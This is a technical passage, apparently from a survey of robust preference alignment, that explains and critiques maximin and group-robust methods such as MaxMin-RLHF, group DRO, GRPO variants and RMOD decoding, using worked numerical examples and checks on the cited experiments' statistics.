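Most of the decline happened between 1:1 and 2:1. At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would have. The accuracies at 1:1, which add up to 137%, also suggest that the groups had a good deal in common. If both groups judged the same pairs of answers, the model was right for exactly one group on each pair where they disagreed, so they must have agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

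After four rounds, the clustering had assigned every simulated user to the correct group. But the groups had opposite written instructions, which made them much easier to separate than real people, who may share some preferences and not others.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell in the next table gives the win rates, in per cent, under the two groups' preferences.

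| Training | School-level / PhD-level | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The most striking difference is between 60.0% and 45.1% for the PhD-level group. With one comparison for each of 50 prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/50), or about 7 percentage points. If two such rates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 10 points, so even this 15-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors. Some of the percentages, such as 51.97 before rounding, cannot come from 50 single comparisons, so GPT-4 probably judged some prompts more than once. That would reduce the error from generating and judging answers, but not the error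 from using so few prompts.

The comparison with the 10:1 model is also biased towards max-min training. The users in the max-min runs appear to have been split evenly between the groups, so the 1:1 model is the fairer baseline. MaxMin-RLHF did better than that model in all six cases, but by less than 3 points on average. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about how satisfied human groups would be.

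### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' results came close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20%, the share in the original experiment. Smaller minorities got worse results, well below those of a model trained on their true reward.

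The reason is that each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. The error in a learned reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has about 4.4 times the error of one trained on the other 9,500. Max-min training can therefore give the minority all the weight and still optimise an inaccurate estimate of its reward.

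Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups' reward models share a layer. This layer learns traits that people generally value, such as clarity, from everyone's comparisons, and each group then has its own weights on those traits. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, the method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. It should help most when the groups have much in common, because the majority's data contains little information about traits that only a minority values.

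### Can a developer pick the worst-off group in advance?

Max-min training would be much cheaper if the developer could identify the right group at the start and run ordinary RLHF on its reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, claim in an appendix that this is possible. Their main method computes the weights on safety constraints before training the language model. For max-min training, they state that the solution always puts all the weight on one group, and that this is the group with the lowest value of

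$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}\big]\Big].$$

Multiplied by β, this is the best score that a tailored model could give the group after the KL penalty.

The short and long replies are a counterexample. With weight *w* on group 1, the weighted rewards of the two replies are 2*w* − 1 and 1 − 2*w*. At β = 1, the best penalised score is

$$\log\frac{e^{2w-1}+e^{1-2w}}{2},$$

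which is 0 at *w* = 1/2 and 0.43 at *w* = 0 or *w* = 1. The correct weights are therefore equal, and the maximin value is 0. Since the two groups tie under the proposed rule, suppose the developer picks group 1. The resulting model gives the short reply 88% of the time, and group 2's expected reward is −0.76, even before the KL penalty. Breaking the tie does not help. If group 2's scores were −1.1 and 1.1, the rule would select group 1 outright and group 2 would get −0.84.

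The mistake probably comes from the order in which the policy and the weights are chosen. Putting all the weight on one group is enough against a fixed policy, but the saddle point may require splitting the weight between groups. An earlier theorem in the paper by Huang and colleagues supports this by showing that the corresponding function of the weights is convex, since a convex function can have its minimum at such a split. In the film-review experiment in *MPO*, the weights settled at about 0.39 on sentiment and 0.61 on length.

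The shortcut does work if the model tailored to one group scores at least as high under every other group's reward model as it does under that group's own. A developer can check this by training the model and scoring it under all the reward models.

### Where zero lies

All these calculations assume that the groups' scores share a zero point, which comparisons can't supply. Take actions A and B, with rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3) for groups 1 and 2. Maximin plays each half the time. If training happens to add 1 to every score for group 1, the rewards become (4, 0) and (1, 3). With *p* as the probability of A, maximin now sets

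$$1+3p=3(1-p),$$

so *p* drops from 1/2 to 1/3. In the original units, group 1 now gets 1 and group 2 gets 2. If the added constant were 3 or more, maximin would never play A, because group 1 would always appear to be at least as well off as group 2. MaxMin-RLHF faces this problem in step 4, where it compares the scores of separately trained reward models.

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary, but it depends on how consistently people choose. If group 2's annotators are careless and choose the better response only 73% of the time instead of 95%, their reward model learns a lead of 1 point instead of 3, even if they care just as much. The rewards become (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the maximin policy chooses B, which group 2 prefers, three quarters of the time instead of half.

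Developers can remove the arbitrary constant in several ways. One is to subtract the group's average score under the reference model, so that the rewards measure improvement. Huang and colleagues do this for safety scores and point out that it also removes constants that vary between prompts. *MPO* cites other work that subtracts the score of the group's least-liked response, and itself subtracts

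$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

which is the best penalised score that the group could get on that prompt. A group's penalised score then equals minus its alignment gap, so maximising the lowest score is the same as minimising the largest gap. In other words, this correction turns maximin into minimax regret.

Each of the three methods gives the same answer whatever constant training adds, but the three answers differ. The table shows the probability of A when the reference model already favours group 1 and outputs A 90% of the time.

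| Zero point for each group | No constant added | 1 added for group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever training produced | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Least-liked response | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reference model's average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best penalised score, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best penalised score, β = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If we measure improvement over the reference model, the model stays where it was, because any move towards B would be a loss for group 1. For the same reason, Syed and Schapire's apprentice had to copy an expert who played only A. This matters in practice if the reference model favours the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a reference model can inherit such a bias from its training data, and uses separate reference models for majority and minority users.

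Setting each group's zero point at its least-liked response avoids this bias, but the worst response a language model can give is usually gibberish. The zero point would then depend on how much the group's reward model penalises gibberish, which has little to do with how well the language model serves the group.

Another remedy is to replace each group's reward with its win rate, the probability that a member of the group prefers the model's response to the reference model's. A constant added to a group's reward cancels out in the comparison, and every win rate lies between 0 and 1. But the reference model has a win rate of 50% against itself for every group, however badly it serves some of them. In the example, maximising the lower win rate also leaves the probability of A at 0.90.

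So removing the constant requires deciding what each group is entitled to. A developer who thinks groups are entitled to equal improvements can use the reference model as the baseline. If the developer thinks the reference model is itself unfair, they need a different baseline, which the comparisons do not determine.

### A larger test with three goals

*MPO* reports a test of MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The researchers put the three reward models' scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compared the result with an equal-weight average of three separately trained models, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate win rates against the original model.

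| KL penalty | Training | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| β = 0.1 | Equal-weight average | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| β = 0.5 | Equal-weight average | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than equal weights at raising the lowest win rate, and it did worse at the stronger penalty. The judges also found the model less helpful after training than before. However, the max-min run used ready-made reward models, while the three separate models were trained directly on preference data. The poor results may therefore reflect a mismatch between the reward models' scores and the judges' judgments rather than a fault in the max-min objective.

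Both experiments also assume that everyone must receive answers from the same policy. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation* criticises this approach and trains a single model to adapt to each user. In the example of the short and long replies, a model that knew each user's group could give both groups a penalised score of 0.43, whereas the max-min model gives them 0. Adapting to each user does not resolve cases where users must share one answer, such as a summary of a public debate.

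### A rival policy as the adversary

Another way to avoid the zero-point problem is to do without scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The objective is

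$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The adversary is now a rival policy optimised to write more popular responses. Since the two players' chances of winning sum to one, the minimax theorem applies. At the saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, both players can use the same policy, and no rival can beat it more than half the time.

Such a policy exists even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives such cycles as a reason to use Nash learning. Here the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

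Developers usually add a KL penalty for each player. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that these penalties give the game a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

Nash learning doesn't protect minorities the way max-min training does, because its preference model still averages over everybody and its adversary can choose only a competing response, not whose preferences to count. If 80% of people always prefer the short reply and 20% always prefer the long one, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives the short reply. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the model still gives the short reply 95% of the time.

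### Annotators who misreport

So far, we have assumed that annotators choose honestly, but an annotator who knows how a developer will use the comparisons may be able to get a model they like better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

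Actions A and B show how a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the developer sets the reward for each group's least-liked response to zero, so that honest reports give the rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3). If members of group 1 deliberately choose A only 73% of the time instead of 95%, their reward model learns a lead of 1 for A instead of 3. Maximin then plays A three quarters of the time, which raises group 1's true expected reward from 1.5 to 2.25 and lowers group 2's to 0.75. Group 1 gains here by understating its preference, but under the average objective it would gain by exaggerating, since two honest groups of equal size would tie and a slightly stronger reported preference would decide the outcome.

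Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible. Their proof covers a method that maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare, so it does not show how much damage one such annotator could do to MaxMin-RLHF.

With *k* annotators, any method that completely prevents manipulation (a strategyproof method) can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must in effect either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Either can turn out badly for nearly everyone. The result concerns average welfare, so it does not directly limit how high a strategyproof method could raise the minimum.

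As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then take the median across annotators, so one person who exaggerates has little influence. They also allow for estimation error by using a pessimistic estimate of welfare. Under some conditions, including that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, the bound on what anyone can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

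But a median resists manipulation by limiting the influence of anyone with unusual preferences, honest or not. If 80% of annotators value brevity and 20% value detail, the median preference for brevity is as strong as it would be without the 20%.

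## Group-robust training without a reward model

MaxMin-RLHF needs a separate reward model for every group, and the zero points of those models are arbitrary. A developer can avoid both problems by training the language model directly on the groups' comparisons, with extra weight on any group whose choices the model predicts badly. The adversary then weights groups by their losses instead of their rewards. However, a group can have a high loss because its choices are hard to predict, even if the model's responses suit it well.

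### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The method comes from research on classifiers that learn shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset in which a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water and most of the landbirds against land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land, and such a network gets these wrong.

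Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss on group *g*. The adversary uses multiplicative weights, so a group's weight grows faster the higher its loss. An earlier version of group DRO put all the weight on the worst group in each round, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable.

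They tested the method on Waterbirds, on CelebA (recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities) and on MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The table shows the percentage of test examples in its worst group that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Full training, average loss | Full training, largest loss | Stopped early, average loss | Stopped early, largest loss |
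|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When all the group losses are close to zero, reweighting the groups has almost no effect. The networks fail only on new examples, especially those from small groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not improve results in this situation. Their figures support this for CelebA and nearly for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

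Regularisation keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, so reducing the loss on one group can increase it on another. Early stopping is one form of regularisation, and a strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Because networks tend to do worse on new examples from small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. At *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 but only 0.03 for a group of 3,500. With the best *C* and the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

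A simpler remedy is to give every group the same fixed weight, whatever its size. After tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, and ordinary training reached 63.7% and 47.8%. Equal weights therefore achieved most of the gain on the image datasets without an adversary. On MultiNLI, however, they reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights correct for differences in group size, but not for differences in how hard the groups are to learn.

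### Direct preference optimisation

Applying this to language models requires a loss for each group's preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from the formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving it for the reward gives

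$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling constant for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

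Before training, *h* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the other, *h* becomes log 4. At β = 1, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put this loss into group DRO. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average loss on group *g*'s comparisons, they solve

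$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_g w_g L_g(\pi).$$

A constant added to all of a group's rewards has no effect on its loss, so the groups' zero points no longer matter. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, and note its group *g*.
2. Calculate the loss, and multiply it by $N/N_g$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the group. This makes up for drawing small groups less often.
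3. Multiply the group's weight by *e* raised to a small step size times the result, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, with a step proportional to $w_g N/N_g$.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when training adjusts only the model's last layer, the error after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The number of rounds the bound requires grows in proportion to $N/N_g$ for the smallest group, so halving that group's share doubles the number of rounds. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over all rounds, but the algorithm returns those from the last round.

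Unlike in MaxMin-RLHF, the prompt in this method identifies the group the model is answering, so the model can give two groups different answers to the same question. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues prove that the max-min and ordinary RLHF objectives then have the same optimal policy, because improving the answers for one group doesn't make them worse for another. The weights matter only if the model cannot fit every group at once, has too little data or stops training early.

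### Opinions from five countries

The main experiment used Gemma-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, and survey questions on topics such as politics and religion. The data included 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country and asked for the opinion of its people. The preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. A majority of 55% therefore had the same effect on training as one of 95%, and the experiment did not test how well the model represented minorities within a country.

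The researchers replaced the logistic loss with the squared loss from Identity Preference Optimization, $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$. The logistic loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so it can push the model towards certainty when the data contain no opposing choices. The squared loss is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, which was 50 in this experiment.

Over five training runs, the robust version had a lower largest loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly. The chart of worst-group accuracy has an axis marked only at 70% and 75%, which suggests a gain of a few points. Only a tenth of the questions were used for testing, about 57 for Egypt and 71 for Japan. An accuracy near 70% on 57 questions has a standard error of 6 points, and repeating the training on the same questions does not remove this error.

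The second and fifth groups received the most weight. If the numbering follows the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of data does not explain its high loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model, which predicted these groups' answers less accurately before the preference training.

### When a high loss doesn't mean bad service

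A model can also have a high loss on a group because the group answers inconsistently, and training cannot remove that part of the loss. Suppose two groups both prefer a short reply to a long one. Members of group 1 choose the short reply 90% of the time. Members of group 2 answer three quarters of the questions at random and otherwise choose as group 1 does, so they choose the short reply 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60% of the time.

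The model doesn't know which group a user belongs to. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the probability *q* that it gives the short reply is also its prediction of how often people choose that reply. If $p_g$ is how often group *g* actually does so, the group's loss is

$$L_g(q)=-p_g\log q-(1-p_g)\log(1-q).$$

Group $g$'s loss is lowest at $q=p_g$, where it is 0.325 for group 1 and 0.673 for group 2. A group's excess loss is its loss minus this minimum. The table compares three training objectives.

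| What training minimises | Chance of the short reply | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 60% | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0 |
| Average loss | 75% | 0.398 | 0.727 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Largest excess loss | 76% | 0.389 | 0.737 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Minimising the largest loss puts all the weight on group 2, although the model already predicts that group as well as possible. Both groups prefer the short reply, but they then get it less often than under the average objective. An adversary who saw their true rewards would have no reason to push the model away from the short reply.

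Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimising the largest group loss doesn't guarantee every group a small excess, meaning the gap between its loss and the best loss achievable for that group. They propose minimising the largest excess instead, which is Savage's minimax regret applied to losses, and prove that under suitable conditions this keeps the excess low for every group.

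In the example, minimising the largest excess instead of the largest loss raises the chance of the short reply from 60% to 76%, still below the 90% rate at which both groups would choose it if everyone paid attention. A developer cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether group 2 is careless or has a weak preference, but could find out by asking some annotators the same question twice.

The developer also has to estimate each group's best achievable loss. One way is to train a separate model for each group and use its loss as the baseline, but a model that memorises a small group's data will have a training loss near zero. The baseline would then be too low, and the group would again appear badly served. Measuring the baseline on held-out data avoids this, but leaves even less data for training on a small group.

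A method can achieve a lower worst-group loss and still choose worse actions. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true rewards. In one variant, with two groups of equal size, the robust squared-loss method had a lower worst-group loss than the version with fixed weights, but the actions it ranked highest fell further short of the best available reward in the worst group.

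### How much data the worst group needs

Learning theorists call the general problem multi-distribution learning. A learner picks one of *M* models and wants its largest expected loss over *K* groups to be within ε of the lowest possible. Testing all the models on each group separately takes about $K\log M/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring constant factors. In *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao proved that about

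$$\frac{\log M+K\log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

are enough. The saving comes from playing the game between learner and adversary while collecting the data. A single example from the current weighted mix of groups shows how all *M* models do on it, so the learner's cost doesn't multiply with the number of groups. The adversary has to compare the groups, and an example from one of them says nothing about the others, which accounts for the second term.

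If log *M* is 1,000 and ε is 0.05, one group needs about 400,000 examples. Ten groups need about 4 million separately but only 409,000 together. Later papers extended the result to many infinite sets of models, replacing log *M* with a measure of the set's complexity.

These savings assume that the learner can repeatedly request more examples from whichever group it chooses. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies learners who can revise their requests only a limited number of times, and proves lower bounds on the data they need. A developer with a fixed set of comparisons can't request any more, so raising the weight of a group with 56 examples just makes the same 56 count for more.

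### Reasoning tasks as groups

The groups can also be tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one model on several kinds of puzzle and give more weight to the kind it solves least often. GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training reasoning models, in which a "group" is instead a set of answers to one prompt. The model writes several answers, a program checks them, and training favours those that score above the set's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

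The training loss is a poor guide for an adversary because it can be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues instead use the tasks' rewards to set the task weights. On its own, this made almost all the weight jump to the worst task and stay there until another became worse. In a run with three tasks, the model almost stopped training on one of them.

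To prevent this, they combine each task's reward $J_k$ with its latest improvement $I_k$ in the score

$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k,$$

and raise the weight of tasks whose score is below the weighted average. A larger λ moves the method closer to strict maximin. They also correct for prompts that teach the model nothing. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the prompts for one are uninformative and only 20% for the other. Without a correction, the first task would supply a fifth of the useful prompts. Their sampler discards uninformative prompts and draws replacements until the useful ones match the weights, or until it reaches a limit.

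With a three-billion-parameter model trained on nine sets of puzzles, the method's worst-task accuracy at λ = 1.2 was 16 points higher than with ordinary training. It was 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger baseline that also discards uninformative prompts. Raising λ lowered the average accuracy. With a seven-billion-parameter model and a mix of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, the method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3.

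A program can check the answers to these tasks, which removes the noise of human comparisons, but a task that the model cannot learn still gets more weight. Its reward is low and does not improve, so both parts of the score increase its weight. Subtracting the best accuracy that the model could reach on each task would correct for this, but nobody knows that accuracy in advance.

### Maximin at each training step

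A developer may want to choose the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, say, and still avoid training steps that sacrifice one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt a method called conflict-averse gradient descent for this purpose. Each objective has its own direct-preference loss with gradient $g_i$, and the developer's weights give the combined gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_ig_i$. A small step *d* reduces loss *i* at the rate $-g_i\cdot d$. The original method chooses the step by solving

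$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ (-g_i\cdot d)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d+g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|,$$

where *c* is below 1. In words, it looks near the ordinary step, $-g_0$, for the one that most improves whichever objective gains least.

For example, suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The ordinary step improves the first objective at a rate of 0.70 and worsens the second at a rate of 0.15. At *c* = 0.4, the maximin step improves both, at rates of 0.57 and 0.18.

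Here too, an adversary chooses weights $p_i$ on the gradients, and the correction to the ordinary step points along the negative of their weighted mix. Chen, Li and colleagues found that these weights could favour an objective the developer considered unimportant, so they cap each $p_i$ at the developer's weight $w_i$. With developer weights of 0.8 and 0.2, adversary weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, which changes the mix from 30:70 to 60:40. But the method then rescales the correction to its full length, so the cap has no effect when the adversary puts all its weight on one objective, as in the example above.

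Maximin affects the path of training here, but not the condition for stopping, because the permitted correction approaches zero as $g_0$ does. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is a critical point of the developer's weighted loss, meaning that its gradient is zero there. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also moves towards such points, where the model can perform much worse on one objective than on the others. But a neural network has many critical points, so a different path can lead to a better result.

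In one experiment, the researchers used 92,858 pairs of summaries to train models to write good, short summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so no step could improve both objectives on those pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but only theirs also improved its brevity score. One of the other two methods used the same losses with fixed weights, so comparing it with theirs directly tests the correction. The safety results were less uniform. When harmlessness had a weight of 0.8, GPT-5.1, acting as a judge that prioritised harmlessness, preferred the answers of some rival models more than half the time.

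## Worst-case weights computed after training

All the language-model methods described so far change the model's parameters, so a developer who adds a reward has to retrain the model. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD; Son and colleagues) leaves the model unchanged and computes worst-case weights while the model generates a response. Adding a reward then requires only a new value function, a small network that predicts how a partly written response will score once finished.

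### Choosing each block of text

RMOD builds a response in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens (words or parts of words). For each block it does the following:

1. Sample *K* candidate blocks from the reference model.
2. For each candidate and each reward, predict the final reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response.
3. Find the worst-case weights for these predictions.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest weighted prediction, and start on the next block.

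Step 3 is the KL-penalised game, with the candidates standing in for all possible continuations. If $V_g(z_k)$ is the predicted reward *g* for candidate $z_k$, the weights solve

$$\min_w\ \log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z_k)\Big),$$

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. There is only one unknown per reward, so this takes little time.

Suppose a user asks how to stay awake all night, and the model drafts three candidates for the next block. At λ = 1, the worst-case weights are 0.21 on helpfulness and 0.79 on safety.

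| Next block | Helpfulness | Safety | Score, equal weights | Score, worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine pills | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Coffee, then a nap | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Go to bed | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

Equal weights select the pills, and RMOD selects going to bed.

In RMOD, the adversary picks new weights for every block, so the weights can depend on the prompt and the text so far. MaxMin-RLHF, the training-time counterpart, averages each group's reward over all prompts, so a surplus on one prompt can make up for a shortfall on another. RMOD doesn't allow this offsetting, which suits safety but can miss useful trade-offs between prompts when the rewards represent groups who use the model many times.

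### What the penalty does to the weights

In the exact solution of the problem, a low λ concentrates the weights on one reward and a high λ makes them nearly equal, as the example shows. Son and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, which they observed when they tried five values of λ from 0.1 to 10. The last column gives the weight after one update of the kind they use, starting from equal weights, with a step size of 1 and the weights rescaled to sum to one.

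| λ | Exact weight on helpfulness | Weight after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

When λ is low, the penalty holds the policy close to the reference model, whose average safety in the example (0.77) is below its average helpfulness (1.13). The policy can't close this gap, so the adversary puts all its weight on safety. When λ is high, the policy can move far enough from the reference model to make the two average rewards equal. The adversary then has to split its weight between them, because the policy could exploit weight placed entirely on one.

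The reported pattern probably comes from stopping the updates early. The size of each update grows with λ, so at a low λ a few updates hardly move the weights from their equal starting values, while at a high λ the first update can overshoot. In practice, raising λ moves the weights from equal towards all the weight on the worst reward. A developer may find this useful, but the resulting weights are not the equilibrium weights.

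The published update also multiplies each candidate's contribution by its probability under the reference model. The candidates are already sampled from that model, so this counts the probabilities twice. Because one block of 16 tokens can be thousands of times as probable as another, a single candidate could determine the weights almost entirely.

### From the equilibrium to the chosen block

Even with exact weights, RMOD would differ from the theory, because the equilibrium is a randomised policy and RMOD always keeps the top candidate. At λ = 1, the equilibrium policy chooses the pills 21% of the time, the coffee 34% and bed 45%, which gives an expected value of 0.94 on both rewards. RMOD would always choose bed, which has a helpfulness of only 0.4. Sampling a candidate with the equilibrium probabilities would take no longer and would be closer to the theory.

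Son and colleagues' main measure also differs from the game's objective, which is the lowest expected value. The measure is the worst-case win rate, in which a response wins if its lowest score is higher than that of a response from the reference model. In the example, the best block on this measure is the coffee and the nap, with a minimum of 0.9, but neither equal weights nor the exact worst-case weights select it.

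The obvious way to optimise this measure is to keep the candidate whose lowest reward is highest. Son and colleagues tried this with 16 complete responses and got a win rate of 52.6%, well below RMOD's. However, they scored those responses directly with the reward models, and they think the method exploited flaws in the harmlessness model. The result therefore doesn't show how well the same rule would work if applied block by block.

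### Does RMOD beat equal weights?

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2b, an open model with two billion parameters, and 1,024 test prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored every response on the two qualities separately.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD, 16 candidates per block | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Most helpful of 16 complete responses | 58.5% | 1.00 |
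| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Equal weights, 16 candidates per block | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| GRPO training with equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| Direct preference optimisation with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

RMOD's lead over equal weights is 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead is well within sampling error. Both methods answered the same prompts, which could make the comparison more precise. But the lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the methods' outcomes differed on no more than about 6% of prompts, which is unlikely because they sample and select their text separately.

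The second row weakens the case for maximin. Choosing the most helpful of 16 responses did about as well as RMOD in under a third of the time, even though it involves no adversary and ignores harmlessness.

The advantage is clearer on the reward models that the value functions had learned to predict. With 16 candidates, the worst-case reward was 1.27 for RMOD and 1.12 for equal weights, and RMOD reached 1.13 with only eight candidates. So the adversary raises the lowest predicted reward, but most of that gain disappears when a different judge scores the responses.

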